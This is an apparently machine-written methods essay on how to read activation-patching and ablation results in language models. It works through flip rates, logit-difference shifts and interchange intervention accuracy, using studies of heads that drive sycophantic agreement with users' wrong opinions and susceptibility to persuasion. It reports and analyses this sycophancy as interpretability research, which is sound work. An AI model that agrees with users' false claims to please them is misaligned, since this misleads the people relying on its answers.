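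The share of the gap should accompany the raw value. If the clean and corrupted prompts give logit differences of equal size and opposite sign, a patch that only brings the logit difference to zero closes 50% of the gap. In the Sydney example, where the two runs stand at −1.0 and +4.5, reaching zero would close 18%. General damage alone may therefore explain a share of 20% or 50%, depending on where the two runs started.

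An interval shows how much the average shift might vary with a different sample of prompts. Pandey uses a paired bootstrap, which resamples the change on each prompt, so differences between the prompts' starting values cancel. With 200 prompts, the procedure draws 200 changes at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Showing the individual changes as well would reveal whether the logit difference moved in the opposite direction on some prompts.

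The bootstrap doesn't measure how much the result depends on the choice of control heads, because every resample uses the same ones. To measure that, a researcher has to repeat the intervention on several control sets and report how much their shifts differ, as well as their average. Pandey averaged over five random draws in the opinion experiment. Reporting the shift for each of five matched sets in Mistral-7B would show whether 0.45 is unusual for 24 heads with weights of that size.

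## When a shift becomes a flip

An intervention flips a model's answer, for example from "No" to "Yes" on the Sydney prompt, only if it moves the logit difference across zero. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the intervention flips the answer. The same shift can flip most of a model's answers or none of them, depending on how far the logit differences were from zero before the intervention.

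### Ways of counting flips

Researchers count flips in different ways. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), a study of small transformers that do arithmetic, counts every pair of inputs on which patching changes the predicted token, even if the new digit is wrong for both inputs.

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) count a flip only when the answer changes from one candidate to the other and the two candidates together hold at least 30% of the probability. The minimum excludes interventions that only damage the model. If damage leaves "dog" with a probability of 0.1% and "cat" with 0.2%, "cat" is the more probable candidate, but the model would output neither. When they patched in a random vector of matching length, only about 2% of the answers counted as flips under this rule.

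In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) use "flip" for an effect of the prompt, in which a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly switches to a wrong option after a hint such as "I think the answer is B." They then patch in the outputs that certain heads had without the hint and count how many flipped answers return to the correct option. This test is stricter than looking for any change, because the patch has to restore one particular answer.

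A change in the agreement rate is not a flip rate either, because flips in opposite directions cancel. If a model agrees with a share $p$ of the opinions before an intervention and $q$ after it, and always answers "Yes" or "No", then

$$|p - q| \;\le\; \text{flip rate} \;\le\; \min(p + q,\; 2 - p - q)$$

In Pandey's test of Gemma-2-2B, the intact model agreed with 32 of 100 wrong opinions, and the model with two restored heads agreed with 58. At least 26 answers changed, and as many as 90 could have, if all 32 "Yes" answers became "No" and 58 of the other 68 became "Yes". For Phi-4, which went from 1 to 41, between 40 and 42 answers changed.

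### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) shows whether the answers changed in the way the explanation predicts, which a flip rate doesn't. It comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. In this theory, an explanation is a small causal model, such as a short program, and each of its variables corresponds to a part of the network. In an interchange intervention, the researcher performs activation patching on both the network and the program. Mueller and colleagues used this method to test carrying in arithmetic addition.

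Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that adds three numbers, supposedly by storing the sum of the first two and then adding the third. If the input is 1, 2 and 3 but the stored sum is replaced with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

IIA is the share of such interventions in which network and explanation give the same answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it over all ordered pairs of inputs, which in slightly simplified notation is

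$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{x' \in X} \mathbb{1}\Big[ E(x; x') = \kappa\big(N(x; x')\big) \Big]$$

$X$ is the set of inputs, and $E(x; x')$ is the explanation's answer to $x$ when one of its variables is set to the value that variable has on $x'$. $N(x; x')$ is the network's output after the corresponding patch. The function $\kappa$ converts this output into an answer, usually by picking the highest-scoring candidate, and the bracket equals 1 if that answer matches the explanation's and 0 otherwise. A shift that leaves the network's answer unchanged therefore has no effect on IIA. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the measure to variables that a network spreads over many neurons.

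IIA also counts the pairs for which the explanation predicts no change, and these can make up most of the total. A toy network in the paper by Geiger and colleagues decides whether two inputs are both true. It answers all four input combinations correctly and has an IIA of 81.25%, with 26 matches in 32 interventions. Working through its weights shows that the explanation predicts a different answer in only 8 of the 32, and that the network gives that answer in 4 of those 8. A patch with no effect would have scored 75%, because it would have matched the other 24 predictions.

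In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues had already identified pairs for which the explanation predicts a change of answer, which they call impactful. When they mapped which parts of a language model carried a given variable, they calculated the success rates from these pairs alone. The same precaution matters for sycophancy. Suppose a model always answers correctly, and the explanation is that a set of heads carries information about whether the opinion is right. With equal numbers of right and wrong opinions, the explanation predicts no change for half of all pairs, so heads with no influence on the answer would still score 50%.

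With well-chosen prompts, a flip can also show what information a patch transferred. Thavarasa and Sukumar gave models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight examples and a number above 5, so the answer was "dog". They then patched in a layer's state from a prompt with the reversed rule and a small number, where the answer was also "dog". If that layer carries the answer word, the output should remain "dog". If it carries the fact that the condition is false, the output should become "cat", which neither prompt produces by itself. In Gemma-3-4B, patching layers 20 to 22 flipped 97% to 100% of the answers, and patching layer 23 flipped none. The share of the gap closed would not be useful here, because both runs prefer the same word and there is almost no gap.

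Even a perfect IIA can be misleading. Thavarasa and Sukumar also trained a procedure to find the part of the state that turns the truth value into the right word. On the words used in training, "dog" and "cat", the part it found had an IIA of 1.00 in all three models. When they applied it to a different pair of words, it flipped almost no answers. The procedure had apparently found something specific to "dog" and "cat" rather than a general mechanism for choosing between two answers.

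### The distance to zero

Suppose an intervention adds the same positive amount $D$ to the logit difference on every prompt, and the model always gives whichever of two answers has the higher logit. A prompt with a logit difference of $L$ flips from "No" to "Yes" exactly when $L$ is below zero and $L + D$ is above it:

$$-D < L < 0$$

The flip rate is therefore the share of prompts in this band. If $G(x)$ is the share with a logit difference below $x$,

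$$\text{flip rate} = G(0) - G(-D) \approx D \cdot g(0) \quad \text{for small } D$$

where $g(0)$ is the density of prompts at zero. A small shift changes many answers if the prompts crowd around zero and few if they don't, whatever its importance to the mechanism.

If the logit differences are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, a shift of $D$ changes the share of "Yes" answers from $\Phi(\mu/\tau)$ to $\Phi((\mu + D)/\tau)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

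| Mean before | Spread | Shift | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 16% | 84% | 68% |
| −2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| −2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.003% | 50% | 50% |
| −2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 16% | 31% | 15% |

The second row's shift is five times as large as the first row's but flips only a thirtieth as many answers. Doubling the second row's shift, as in the third row, raises the flip rate from about 2% to 50%. A sample of 100 prompts from the second row has a one-in-ten chance of containing no flips, even though every logit difference has moved by twice the spread.

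Real interventions shift some prompts more than others, and sometimes in opposite directions. Suppose half the prompts start with a logit difference of −0.5 and move up by 1, while the other half start at +0.5 and move down by 1. Every answer flips, but the average shift is zero and the share of "Yes" answers stays at 50%. The flips are visible only when we compare the answers prompt by prompt.

### A shift without flips in Mistral-7B

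Pandey also tried restoring heads in Mistral-7B. With all 1,024 heads ablated, the logit difference was −1.43. Restoring the top-ranked shared heads raised it by 0.56, to −0.87, which is 39% of the way to zero. The model agreed with none of the wrong opinions at any K Pandey tested. Because no answer flipped, Pandey left Mistral-7B out of the table of faithfulness curves, which covers only the four models in which restoring heads produced agreement.

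The lack of flips limits how much the logit differences could have varied. We can estimate that limit by assuming that they were normally distributed with a mean of −0.87, that "Yes" and "No" were the main candidates, and that Pandey used 100 prompts, as for the other four models. With a standard deviation of 1.0, about 19 prompts should have ended above zero. With 0.5, about four should have, and the chance of seeing none is under 2%. With 0.4, that chance is 22%. The standard deviation was therefore probably below 0.5. But if a third token such as "Actually" had the highest logit, agreement would have stayed at 0% whatever the logit difference, and we could infer nothing about the standard deviation.

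A small spread across prompts would not be surprising. If Pandey used the same replacement values for every prompt, the fully ablated model had a logit difference of −1.43 on all of them, and any variation after the heads were restored came from those heads. In that case, the heads raised the logit difference by at most 1.43 on any prompt, about two and a half times the average increase.

The heads may also have come fairly close to changing some answers, which the row of zeros doesn't show. If the spread was 0.4, raising the average by another 0.36 would have produced 10% agreement.

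The meaning of the 0% result also depends on how often the intact model agreed, which Pandey does not report for this experiment. In another experiment, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B agreed with 28% of wrong opinions. If the model tested here behaved similarly, the shared heads failed the keep-only test, because they reproduced none of its sycophancy. If the intact model never agreed, 0% matches it perfectly, but there was no sycophancy for the heads to reproduce.

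### A detection signal or a general push

Pandey interprets the result as showing that the heads carry the "detection signal", the information that the user is wrong, but can't push the output across the decision boundary on their own. Pandey suggests this is because later components in the model compete with them.

The appeal to competition adds little. The other 1,000 heads were off, so any opposition had to come from the MLPs, from the values that replaced the ablated heads, or from within the shared set. We also don't need opposition to explain the outcome, because the logit difference started at −1.43 and the heads added 0.56, which was too little to make it positive.

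The best support for the signal itself is the patching result for Mistral-7B, where the shared heads accounted for 19.4% of the gap and random heads for 1.0%. Patching can have an effect only if the heads' outputs differ between the two runs, so these heads carry something that depends on the opinion. They also scored 12.9% on Pandey's measure of necessity, which uses mean ablation, while random heads scored 0.5%. But in both experiments the rest of the model was working and could supply the heads with their usual input. In the restoration experiment, the heads that would normally bring them information about the question were off.

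The 0.56 shift could instead be an unspecific effect of switching some heads back on. Restoring all 1,024 heads would return the logit difference to its intact value. If that value is above −1.43, restoring many other groups of heads might also raise the logit difference, and Pandey reports no curve for random heads. Normalisation could also produce the shift without any head favouring "Yes". If the restored heads made the final state 64% longer but added nothing for or against either answer, rescaling alone would change the logit difference from −1.43 to −0.87. A 64% increase is a lot for 24 heads to add, though the MLPs respond to the heads' outputs and could also contribute.

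The direction of the shift is another reason for doubt. Zeroing the same heads in the otherwise intact model also moved the logit difference towards agreement, by 0.45 (zeroing heads with similar weights moved it by 0.31). If the heads had a fixed effect on the answer, removing and restoring them would shift the logit difference in opposite directions, so at least one of the two shifts must depend on the state of the rest of the model.

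Pandey's evidence makes it plausible that these heads carry information about the opinion in the intact model, but it does not show that this information caused the 0.56. As with Phi-4, prompts with right opinions would help separate the signal from a general push towards "Yes". If the restored heads still carry the signal, the logit differences for right and wrong opinions should move apart. If both end up near −0.87, the heads are pushing towards "Yes" regardless of the user's opinion.

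### Why a flip can be stronger evidence

Sycophancy is a pattern of answers, so an experiment in which no answer changes doesn't show that a set of heads produces it. Mistral-7B's shared heads may contribute to agreement, but on Pandey's evidence they don't produce it by themselves.

A flip also shows that the intervention's effect outweighs the original logit difference, which combines the influence of all the model's components on that prompt. A partial shift is much easier to achieve. Moving the logit difference from −1.43 past zero would take three sets of heads as strong as Mistral-7B's, so the shift is compatible with the shared heads being one minor influence among several.

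General damage to the model explains some flips less convincingly than it explains shifts, because damage tends to move the logit difference towards zero but not far past it. This argument fails if the damaged model defaults to one answer, because an intervention that always produces "Yes" will flip every "No".

A default answer is less of a problem when there are several options and the right one varies. Gupta and colleagues ranked heads by how many hint-induced flips each one reversed, then patched the top eight together. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this restored the correct option for 69% to 92% of the flips in the test sets. Patching eight random heads restored it for at most 8%. The test sets didn't overlap with the data used to choose the heads, except for a fifth of Llama's. They tested four kinds of hint, including an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. In two of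 the models, they also chose heads with one kind of hint left out, and patching those heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the flips that kind caused.

These results are good evidence that a few heads carry much of the hint's influence on the answer. But the same heads contributed only modestly to sycophancy on questions with free-form answers, and in Qwen-2.5-14B the effect was spread over more heads.

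### What flips miss

A high flip rate may reflect the choice of prompts more than the strength of the heads. In the first row of the table above, a shift of only 0.2 flips 68% of the answers because nearly all the prompts start with a logit difference close to zero. On such prompts, any component that shifts the logit difference slightly in the right direction would appear to control the behaviour.

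Counting flips can also attribute to one head a change that several heads produced together. Suppose a prompt has a logit difference of −1.0 and three heads each add 0.4 when restored. Restoring them in turn gives −0.6, −0.2 and +0.2, so the answer changes with the third head. The heads contribute equally, and whichever is restored last causes the flip. Ranking heads by the flips each causes alone would give all three a score of zero.

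When a model nearly always gives the same answer, many real effects leave the agreement rate unchanged. Mean-ablating Qwen3-8B's shared heads left agreement at 100%, and so did removing Pandey's sycophancy direction (the average difference between the model's state on wrong and right opinions). An effect appeared only in the logit difference, which patching shifted by −0.31.

Pandey's explanation for the unchanged rate, that 100% leaves no headroom for a decrease, is wrong. A rate of 100% can only fall, and zeroing the same heads did lower it by 61 points. The smaller effects probably didn't change the rate because the logit differences started too far above zero. Zeroing the heads shifted the logit difference by −1.64. If that figure and the 61 points come from the same prompts, and the shift was about equal on all of them, then 61% of the prompts started between 0 and 1.64. A shift of −0.31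 could flip only those that started below 0.31.

Llama-3.3-70B agreed with 3.5% of wrong opinions, and mean-ablating its shared heads raised that rate by only 3 points. Pandey again attributes the small rise to a lack of headroom, but removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 27 points. A low starting rate doesn't prevent a rise, although it may take a large shift to produce one.

A floor effect can also distort comparisons between models. Gupta and colleagues count a flip only if the model answers correctly without the hint. Four of the six base models (models without assistant training) rarely answered correctly without it when the questions were in chat format, so they had few answers that could flip. In that format, alignment training seemed to make four of the models more likely to follow hints. When the base and aligned versions were both given the questions as plain text,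 the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

Finally, the flip rate hides how far an intervention moved the model. In Gemma-3-12B, Thavarasa and Sukumar patched a group of ten heads and flipped 91% of the answers, which suggests that these heads do nearly all the work. Yet they moved the logit difference only 58% of the way to its value in the other run. The two results are compatible because a patch flips the answer as soon as

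$$\text{share of the gap closed} > \frac{|L_{\text{before}}|}{|L_{\text{before}}| + |L_{\text{other run}}|}$$

assuming that the two runs have logit differences on opposite sides of zero. If they are equally far from it, closing just over half the gap is enough. In the Sydney example, the threshold is 18% for patching towards "Yes" but 82% for patching the other way.

### Matching the reading to the claim

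The choice between the two readings depends on what the researcher claims about the heads.

| Claim | Evidence it needs most |
|---|---|
| The heads produce the behaviour without the others | answers on each prompt, compared with the intact model's |
| The heads push towards agreement | direction and size of the shift, compared with other heads |
| One head contributes more than another | shifts on the same prompts |
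| The heads carry a particular piece of information | IIA on pairs where the explanation predicts a flip, repeated on new material |
| Training changed how strongly something influences the model | a graded measure on the same prompts |

Gupta and colleagues count reversed flips to test which heads matter, but they compare stages of training mainly by how much a hint raises the probability of the wrong option. That measure increased between the last two stages in 12 of 13 comparisons, including cases where the hint made the wrong option more likely without making it the answer. Near 0 and 1, probabilities change little even when the logits change a lot, so the logit difference would be a useful addition.

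Readers need both the flips and the logit-difference shift to interpret either one. Pandey reports agreement rates for Phi-4's faithfulness curve but no logit differences, and a shift for Mistral-7B but no flips. These results don't establish that the single head in Phi-4 has a larger effect than the shared heads in Mistral-7B. If Phi-4's logit differences were just below zero before that head was restored, the head could have produced its 41% agreement with a shift smaller than Mistral-7B's 0.56.

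A scatter plot with one point per prompt would show which shifts became flips, with the logit difference before the intervention on the horizontal axis and the logit difference after it on the vertical axis. Points in the upper-left quadrant are answers that flipped from "No" to "Yes". Each point's height above the diagonal is its shift, and points just below the horizontal axis are answers that a slightly stronger intervention would have changed.

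## Changing one head in an otherwise intact model

When Pandey restored a single head in Phi-4, the other 1,599 heads were off. A researcher can also change one head while the rest of the model works normally, either by patching in the head's output from a matched prompt or by ablating it. All three experiments involve a single head (K = 1), but they test different things, so the same head can flip the model's answer in one and have no effect in another.

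| Experiment | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Restore one head with all the others off | The head can produce this answer without the other heads, at least in a badly damaged model. | The head can't produce the answer alone. The intact model may still depend on it. |
| Patch one head in an intact run | Whatever differs in the head's output between the two prompts is enough to change the answer, given everything the prompts share. | That difference is not enough by itself. Other heads may carry the same information, or the effect may be too small. |
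| Remove one head from an intact run | The answer depended on the head, or the replacement value pushed it the other way. | The model can give the answer without the head. It may still use the head when it is there. |

### AND, OR and additive heads

Suppose two heads, A and B, can each carry a signal that the user's opinion is right. On the Canberra prompt, both signals are present and the model answers "Yes". On the Sydney prompt, both are absent, the logit difference is −1.0, and the model answers "No". For simplicity, suppose the logit difference is also −1.0 when every head is off.

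In an AND arrangement, the model answers "Yes" only if it receives both signals. In an OR arrangement, either signal is enough. In an additive arrangement, each signal raises the logit difference by 0.8, so it is −0.2 with one signal and +0.6 with both. The table shows how each experiment on head A affects the logit difference.

| Arrangement | Restore only A (Canberra prompt) | Patch A from the Canberra run (Sydney prompt) | Remove A (Canberra prompt) |
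|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1.0 → −1.0 | −1.0 → −1.0 | +2.0 → −1.0, flip |
| OR | −1.0 → +2.0, flip | −1.0 → +2.0, flip | +2.0 → +2.0 |
| additive | −1.0 → −0.2 | −1.0 → −0.2 | +0.6 → −0.2, flip |
| AND, with B the same on both prompts | −1.0 → −1.0 | −1.0 → +2.0, flip | +2.0 → −1.0, flip |

When two heads combine as an OR, removing either one changes nothing because the other still carries the signal, so someone who only removed heads one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. When they combine as an AND, removing heads one at a time identifies both, but restoring or patching only one has no effect.

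In the additive row, the head's effect is the same size in every experiment, a logit-difference shift of 0.8. Only removal flips the answer, because that run started 0.6 from zero and the others started 1.0 from zero.

In the last row, patching A has an effect but restoring it does not. B carries information that both prompts contain, such as the fact that the user wants an opinion confirmed, and A's signal matters only in combination with that information. B is on when the researcher patches A, but restoring A is done with every other head off, including B.

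To tell these arrangements apart, a researcher has to change both heads together as well as each one alone. Under OR, removing both heads flips the answer, although removing either one alone doesn't. But a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, so it is usually practical to test only the pairs the researcher has some reason to suspect.

### One head that persuasion passes through

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found single heads with unusually large effects. They gave four models multiple-choice factual questions, preceded either by a neutral sentence or by a passage arguing for a particular wrong option. They kept the cases in which the model was right after the neutral sentence and chose the promoted option after the passage. For Llama-3 8B, this left 277 question-passage pairs. They then reran the persuasive prompt with one head's output copied from the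 neutral run, and repeated this for every head.

The restoration score is the average rise in the probability of the right answer. Head 24 in layer 17 of Llama-3 (L17H24) scored 47 percentage points. The next-highest head scored 12 points, and most scored close to zero.

A restoration score measures how much a patch raises the probability of the right option, not how many answers it flips from wrong to right. The right option can rise to just under 50% and still lose to another option, so a rise of 47 points on every prompt could in principle leave all the answers wrong, though that would be a strange coincidence. In Gemma-3 12B, the best head scored 66 points, so at least 31% of its patches must have produced the right answer. A patch can add at most 50 points if the answer stays wrong, and at most 100 if it becomes right.

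Sun and colleagues did count changed answers in a test without persuasion, using BBQ, a set of questions about short scenarios. The shorter version of each scenario leaves the question open, so the right answer is "cannot be determined". The longer version adds the missing evidence. For 500 pairs in each model, they copied one head's output from the run on the longer version into the run on the shorter one and checked whether the model now gave the answer that the evidence supports. In the table, the margin is the logit of the supported answer minus the logit of "cannot be determined".

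| Model and head | Persuasion: restoration score | BBQ: shift in the margin | BBQ: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, L17H24 | 47 points | +4.64 | 44.6% |
| Gemma-3 12B, L29H11 | 66 points | +11.03 | 47.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B, L18H19 | 36 points | +3.05 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, L24H29 | 28 points | +11.29 | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, L24H31 | 36 points | +8.72 | 1.4% |

The head with the largest shift, Qwen's L24H29, changed only 6% of the answers. Qwen's margin started at −22.80 on average, so a shift of 11.29 brought it about halfway to zero. OLMo's head shifted the margin about a quarter as much but changed 40% of the answers.

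Qwen also has two important heads in the same layer. Patching them together raised the probability of the right answer on persuasion prompts by 80 points, compared with 64 points for the sum of their separate effects. This looks like an AND arrangement, but additive effects on the logits could also produce it, because probability isn't linear in the logits. Comparing the joint logit shift with the sum of the separate shifts would help to distinguish the two explanations.

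L17H24 has so much influence because the effects of the whole persuasive passage converge on it. The head copies whichever answer option it attends to, and persuasion changes which option that is. When Sun and colleagues copied only the head's attention pattern from the neutral run, the right answer still gained 42 of the 47 points. Heads in earlier layers respond to the passage and alter the internal state at the answer options, which redirects L17H24's attention.

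The flips from patching L17H24 show that much of the effect of persuasion passes through this head, but not that the head detects persuasion. The BBQ result makes this narrower reading more likely, because there the same head passes on evidence that the model should follow. Patching eight earlier heads together also closed 46% of the gap in the right answer's probability between the persuasive prompt and a version whose passage no longer named the wrong option.

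### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, both patched and removed heads in the same models, so the two methods can be compared directly. They used four-option science questions, with or without a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion but answered with the user's wrong option when the opinion was included. Llama-3.1-8B adopted at least one wrong opinion on 33% of the questions it reliably answered correctly without one.

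Before any head was removed, all the answers under a misleading opinion were wrong. Zero-ablating a single head in Llama restored the correct answer on up to 44% of the questions, and no head tested lowered accuracy without the opinion by more than 6 percentage points. The largest effect of a single head was 16% in Mistral-7B and 18% in Gemma-2-9B.

Patching heads with their outputs from the run without the opinion also reduced agreement. Patching four heads in Llama lowered it from 100% to 13.5%, and patching more made little further difference. It took ten heads to lower agreement to 18.6% in Mistral and twenty to lower it to 13.1% in Gemma.

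Patching and removal ranked the heads differently. Chen and colleagues explain that a head that carries the user's opinion may also have other functions. Patching replaces only the part of the head's output that changes when the user states an opinion, whereas removal deletes all of it. A head with a strong opinion signal can therefore rank high under patching and low under removal, because the model needs the rest of its output. So for removal, Chen and colleagues ranked the heads by the accuracy that remained with and without the opinion.

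Chen and colleagues' selection of questions calls for some caution. Every answer under the opinion was wrong, so any disturbance could only raise accuracy, and answers that had barely switched to the user's option would be the first to switch back. Sun and colleagues excluded such near-ties by requiring the chosen option to lead by at least 10 percentage points. Chen and colleagues did not, and they report no removals of random heads for comparison. Accuracy without the opinion fell only slightly, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation for an effect of 44%. This is weaker evidence against general damage for effects of 16% or 18%, because the screening also favoured questions on which the model's original answer was unusually stable.

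The output of the opinion heads seems to be useful only in its original context. Chen and colleagues copied head outputs between runs on unrelated trivia questions and measured how much more likely the wrong answer from the source question became. Copying the outputs of heads in later layers, which bring the chosen answer to the last position, had a clear effect, while copying those of the opinion heads had about a fifth as much. The opinion heads apparently carry something like "the answer that the user named", which later heads have to look up in the prompt.

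That corresponds to the last row of the table for heads A and B. If every other head were off, nothing could do the lookup, so restoring an opinion head would probably have no effect, however important it is in the intact model. Conversely, the head that Pandey restored in Phi-4 changed answers in isolation, but the intact model may not use it in the same way.

The choice of matched prompt also determines which heads an experiment can find. Pandey's pairs contrast wrong opinions with right ones, so they pick out heads that respond to whether the opinion is true. Chen and colleagues contrast an opinion with no opinion, and they think Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the opinion. When they rephrased the opinion as a description of the wrong answer, eight of the ten strongest early heads stayed the same. When they replaced it with doubt ("Are you sure?"), only four did.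 An opinion head that matters for one form of sycophancy therefore may not matter for another.

### Misleading cues and heads in a chain

Gupta and colleagues have similar evidence for small groups of heads. Besides the eight-head sets that reversed most flips in three models, they studied the Llama-3.1-8B base model, which has had no assistant training. On questions where an assistant-trained model followed a misleading cue, the base model followed it 22% of the time. Putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised this to 69%. On a larger set of questions, patching six heads undid about half of the flips the dialogue turns had caused, while patching random heads undid at most 7%.

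Three of the six are "readers", which attend most strongly to the letter of the option in the cue. The other three are "writers", whose output has a large effect on the answer when patched. Patching the writers alone had almost as large an effect as patching all six. We would expect this if the readers affect the answer through the writers, because giving the writers their uncued outputs already blocks that effect. Adding up the effects of single heads in such a chain counts the same influence more than once.

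However, the evidence for this chain is limited. Gupta and colleagues traced the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2b, where the writers also passed on the effect of three random heads from the same layers. The writers therefore probably combine the effects of many heads, which would make them more important than any one reader.

### An answer that needs at least seven heads

In other cases no single head has a large effect, even though the circuit as a whole works. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how three base models learn arbitrary labels from examples. The prompt lists sentences, each followed by an invented label such as "foo" or "bar", and the model must label a new sentence. The score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label, measured in nats. A score of 1 nat means the right label is about 2.7 times as likely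 as the other.

No head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer. A margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads, since six could supply only 1.2. A change of 1.3 nats between two prompts needs at least four, because one head can go from −0.2 to +0.2. This is close to the additive arrangement, except that about ninety heads compare the new sentence with the examples and copy the matching labels.

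The single heads carry information but have little effect on their own. Gao and Gao found that one of these heads could already distinguish the two classes of sentence by its attention pattern, but its output was too small to decide the answer. They also found that amplifying a few of the heads could not replace the others.

The heads that perform the earlier step are similar. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence to the position of its label. None of them accounted for more than 5% of the effect of changing an example sentence to the other class, while the top twenty together accounted for between 64% and 92%. Removing six of them did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers, so a researcher who had tested only those six might have dismissed the whole group.

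Gao and Gao report that the heads they named are enough to reproduce the behaviour alone. A set of heads can therefore pass a keep-only test even if none of them would stand out in a K=1 experiment. The size of the unit being patched also matters. In these models, several heads share one set of keys and values. Patching the shared values one group at a time in Qwen3-4B showed that three of 72 groups carried about half of the effect of swapping the labels. The label's identity is therefore fairly concentrated, although the same circuit spreads the sentence's class over many heads.

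### Information that the answer hardly uses

A head can also represent something well without having much effect on the answer. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examined how Mistral-7B represents 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. For every pair of groups, Robbani compared the distance between the model's representations with the distance between the groups' answers in American opinion surveys. The two distances correlated at many heads, and at head 16 in layer 11 (L11H16) the correlation was significant for all six kinds of group tested, such as those combining age with party or race with religion.

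A probe on this head gave predictions 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers, but the model used little of this information. Replacing one group's whole identity with another's in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2% of their error, and the shift was not consistently towards the other group's real opinions.

If changing the entire description of the group barely moves the answer, patching in one head's output from a run with a different description is unlikely to move it more. A null result for L11H16 would then reflect the answer's weak dependence on the group at least as much as the head's role.

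Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer at the words that name the group, a much stronger intervention than patching one head. The clearest effect was in one of the kinds of group that the model represents least faithfully. For the most faithfully represented kind, no layer had an effect that survived correction for the number of layers tested. With only 12 pairs of groups of each kind, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The results are good evidence that more faithful representation doesn't mean more influence on the answer, but weaker evidence that any particular layer has no influence.

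### Backup heads and self-repair

A head may have a large effect on the answer and still appear unimportant when removed, because other parts of the model compensate. Wang and colleagues reported an early example in GPT-2 small in 2022. When they removed all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because eight backup heads took over.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer often compensated. They named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Sun and colleagues cite this work as a reason that patching, like removal, can hide a component's importance.

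Self-repair differs from the OR arrangement, in which both heads always carry the signal and removing one leaves the other's output unchanged. In self-repair, removing a head causes its backup to change its output. Suppose a head contributes +2.0 to the logit difference and its backup contributes +0.1. If removing the head raises the backup's contribution to +1.9, the total falls by only 0.2, so the head appears to have contributed a tenth of what it did.

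A researcher can detect this by removing the head while holding later heads at their outputs from the intact run. In the example, the backup then stays at +0.1 and the total falls by the full 2.0. If removing the head has a much larger effect when the later heads are held fixed, those heads were compensating. If the effect is small either way, the head may contribute little, or another head may already have been carrying the same signal. Only removing both heads can reveal that redundancy. Holding outputs fixed also puts the model in an artificial state, so the result measures what the head contributed, not whether the model depends on it.

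Gao and Gao, as well as Sun and colleagues, use the same technique for another purpose, to check which components pass an effect on. When Sun and colleagues patched earlier layers while holding the attention patterns of L17H24 and its counterparts fixed, much of the effect on the answer disappeared.

### Pandey's 70-billion-parameter models

Mean-ablating the 51 shared heads of Llama-3.3-70B raised agreement by only 3 percentage points. Pandey attributes this small effect to redundancy and concludes that, at this scale, the heads are sufficient for the behaviour but not uniquely necessary.

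Patching the shared heads moved the logit difference towards its value in the other run, while patching random heads or heads with similar weights had almost no effect. The effect therefore seems specific to the shared heads. But the patch closed only about 13% of the gap, even with the rest of the model intact, which is far short of passing a keep-only test.

Pandey also cites the 27-point rise in agreement after removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream. That experiment removes the direction regardless of which components wrote it, so it doesn't show how much of the effect is due to the 51 heads.

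Pandey also patched only what each head sends directly to the output. For sycophancy in Llama-3.3-70B, the shared heads restored on average 2,248 times as much of the gap as the other heads. Like Phi-4's ratio of 41, this ratio may be large mostly because the other heads restored so little, so it is hard to interpret without the absolute figures.

These results support the more modest claim that, in the 70B models, the shared heads carry information about the opinion that affects the answer, and do so far more than comparable heads.

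The small effect of removal could have explanations other than redundancy. The average that replaced the heads' outputs may have preserved some of their information, or the logit differences may have moved without crossing zero. Zeroing the same heads apparently shifted the logit difference by +4.60, far more than zeroing heads with similar weights did. Removal may therefore have a large and specific effect that the agreement rate after mean ablation didn't show.

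Pandey describes the failure of the removal test at this scale as expected, because larger models are thought to spread information over more components. That may well be true, but if a large effect is taken to show that the heads are necessary and a small one that the model is redundant, no result can count against the circuit. A researcher could test for redundancy separately. If the model is redundant, removing the shared heads together with the suspected backups should have a much larger effect than removing either group alone. If the backups repair the damage, their outputs should also change when the shared heads are missing.

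### How to word a K=1 result

If restoring a head flips the model's answer, that shows only that the head can produce the behavior. In Phi-4, restoring one head with all the others ablated can produce agreement with wrong opinions, assuming the model didn't already agree when every head was ablated. This doesn't show that the head causes sycophancy in the intact model, which agreed with only one of the 100 wrong opinions.

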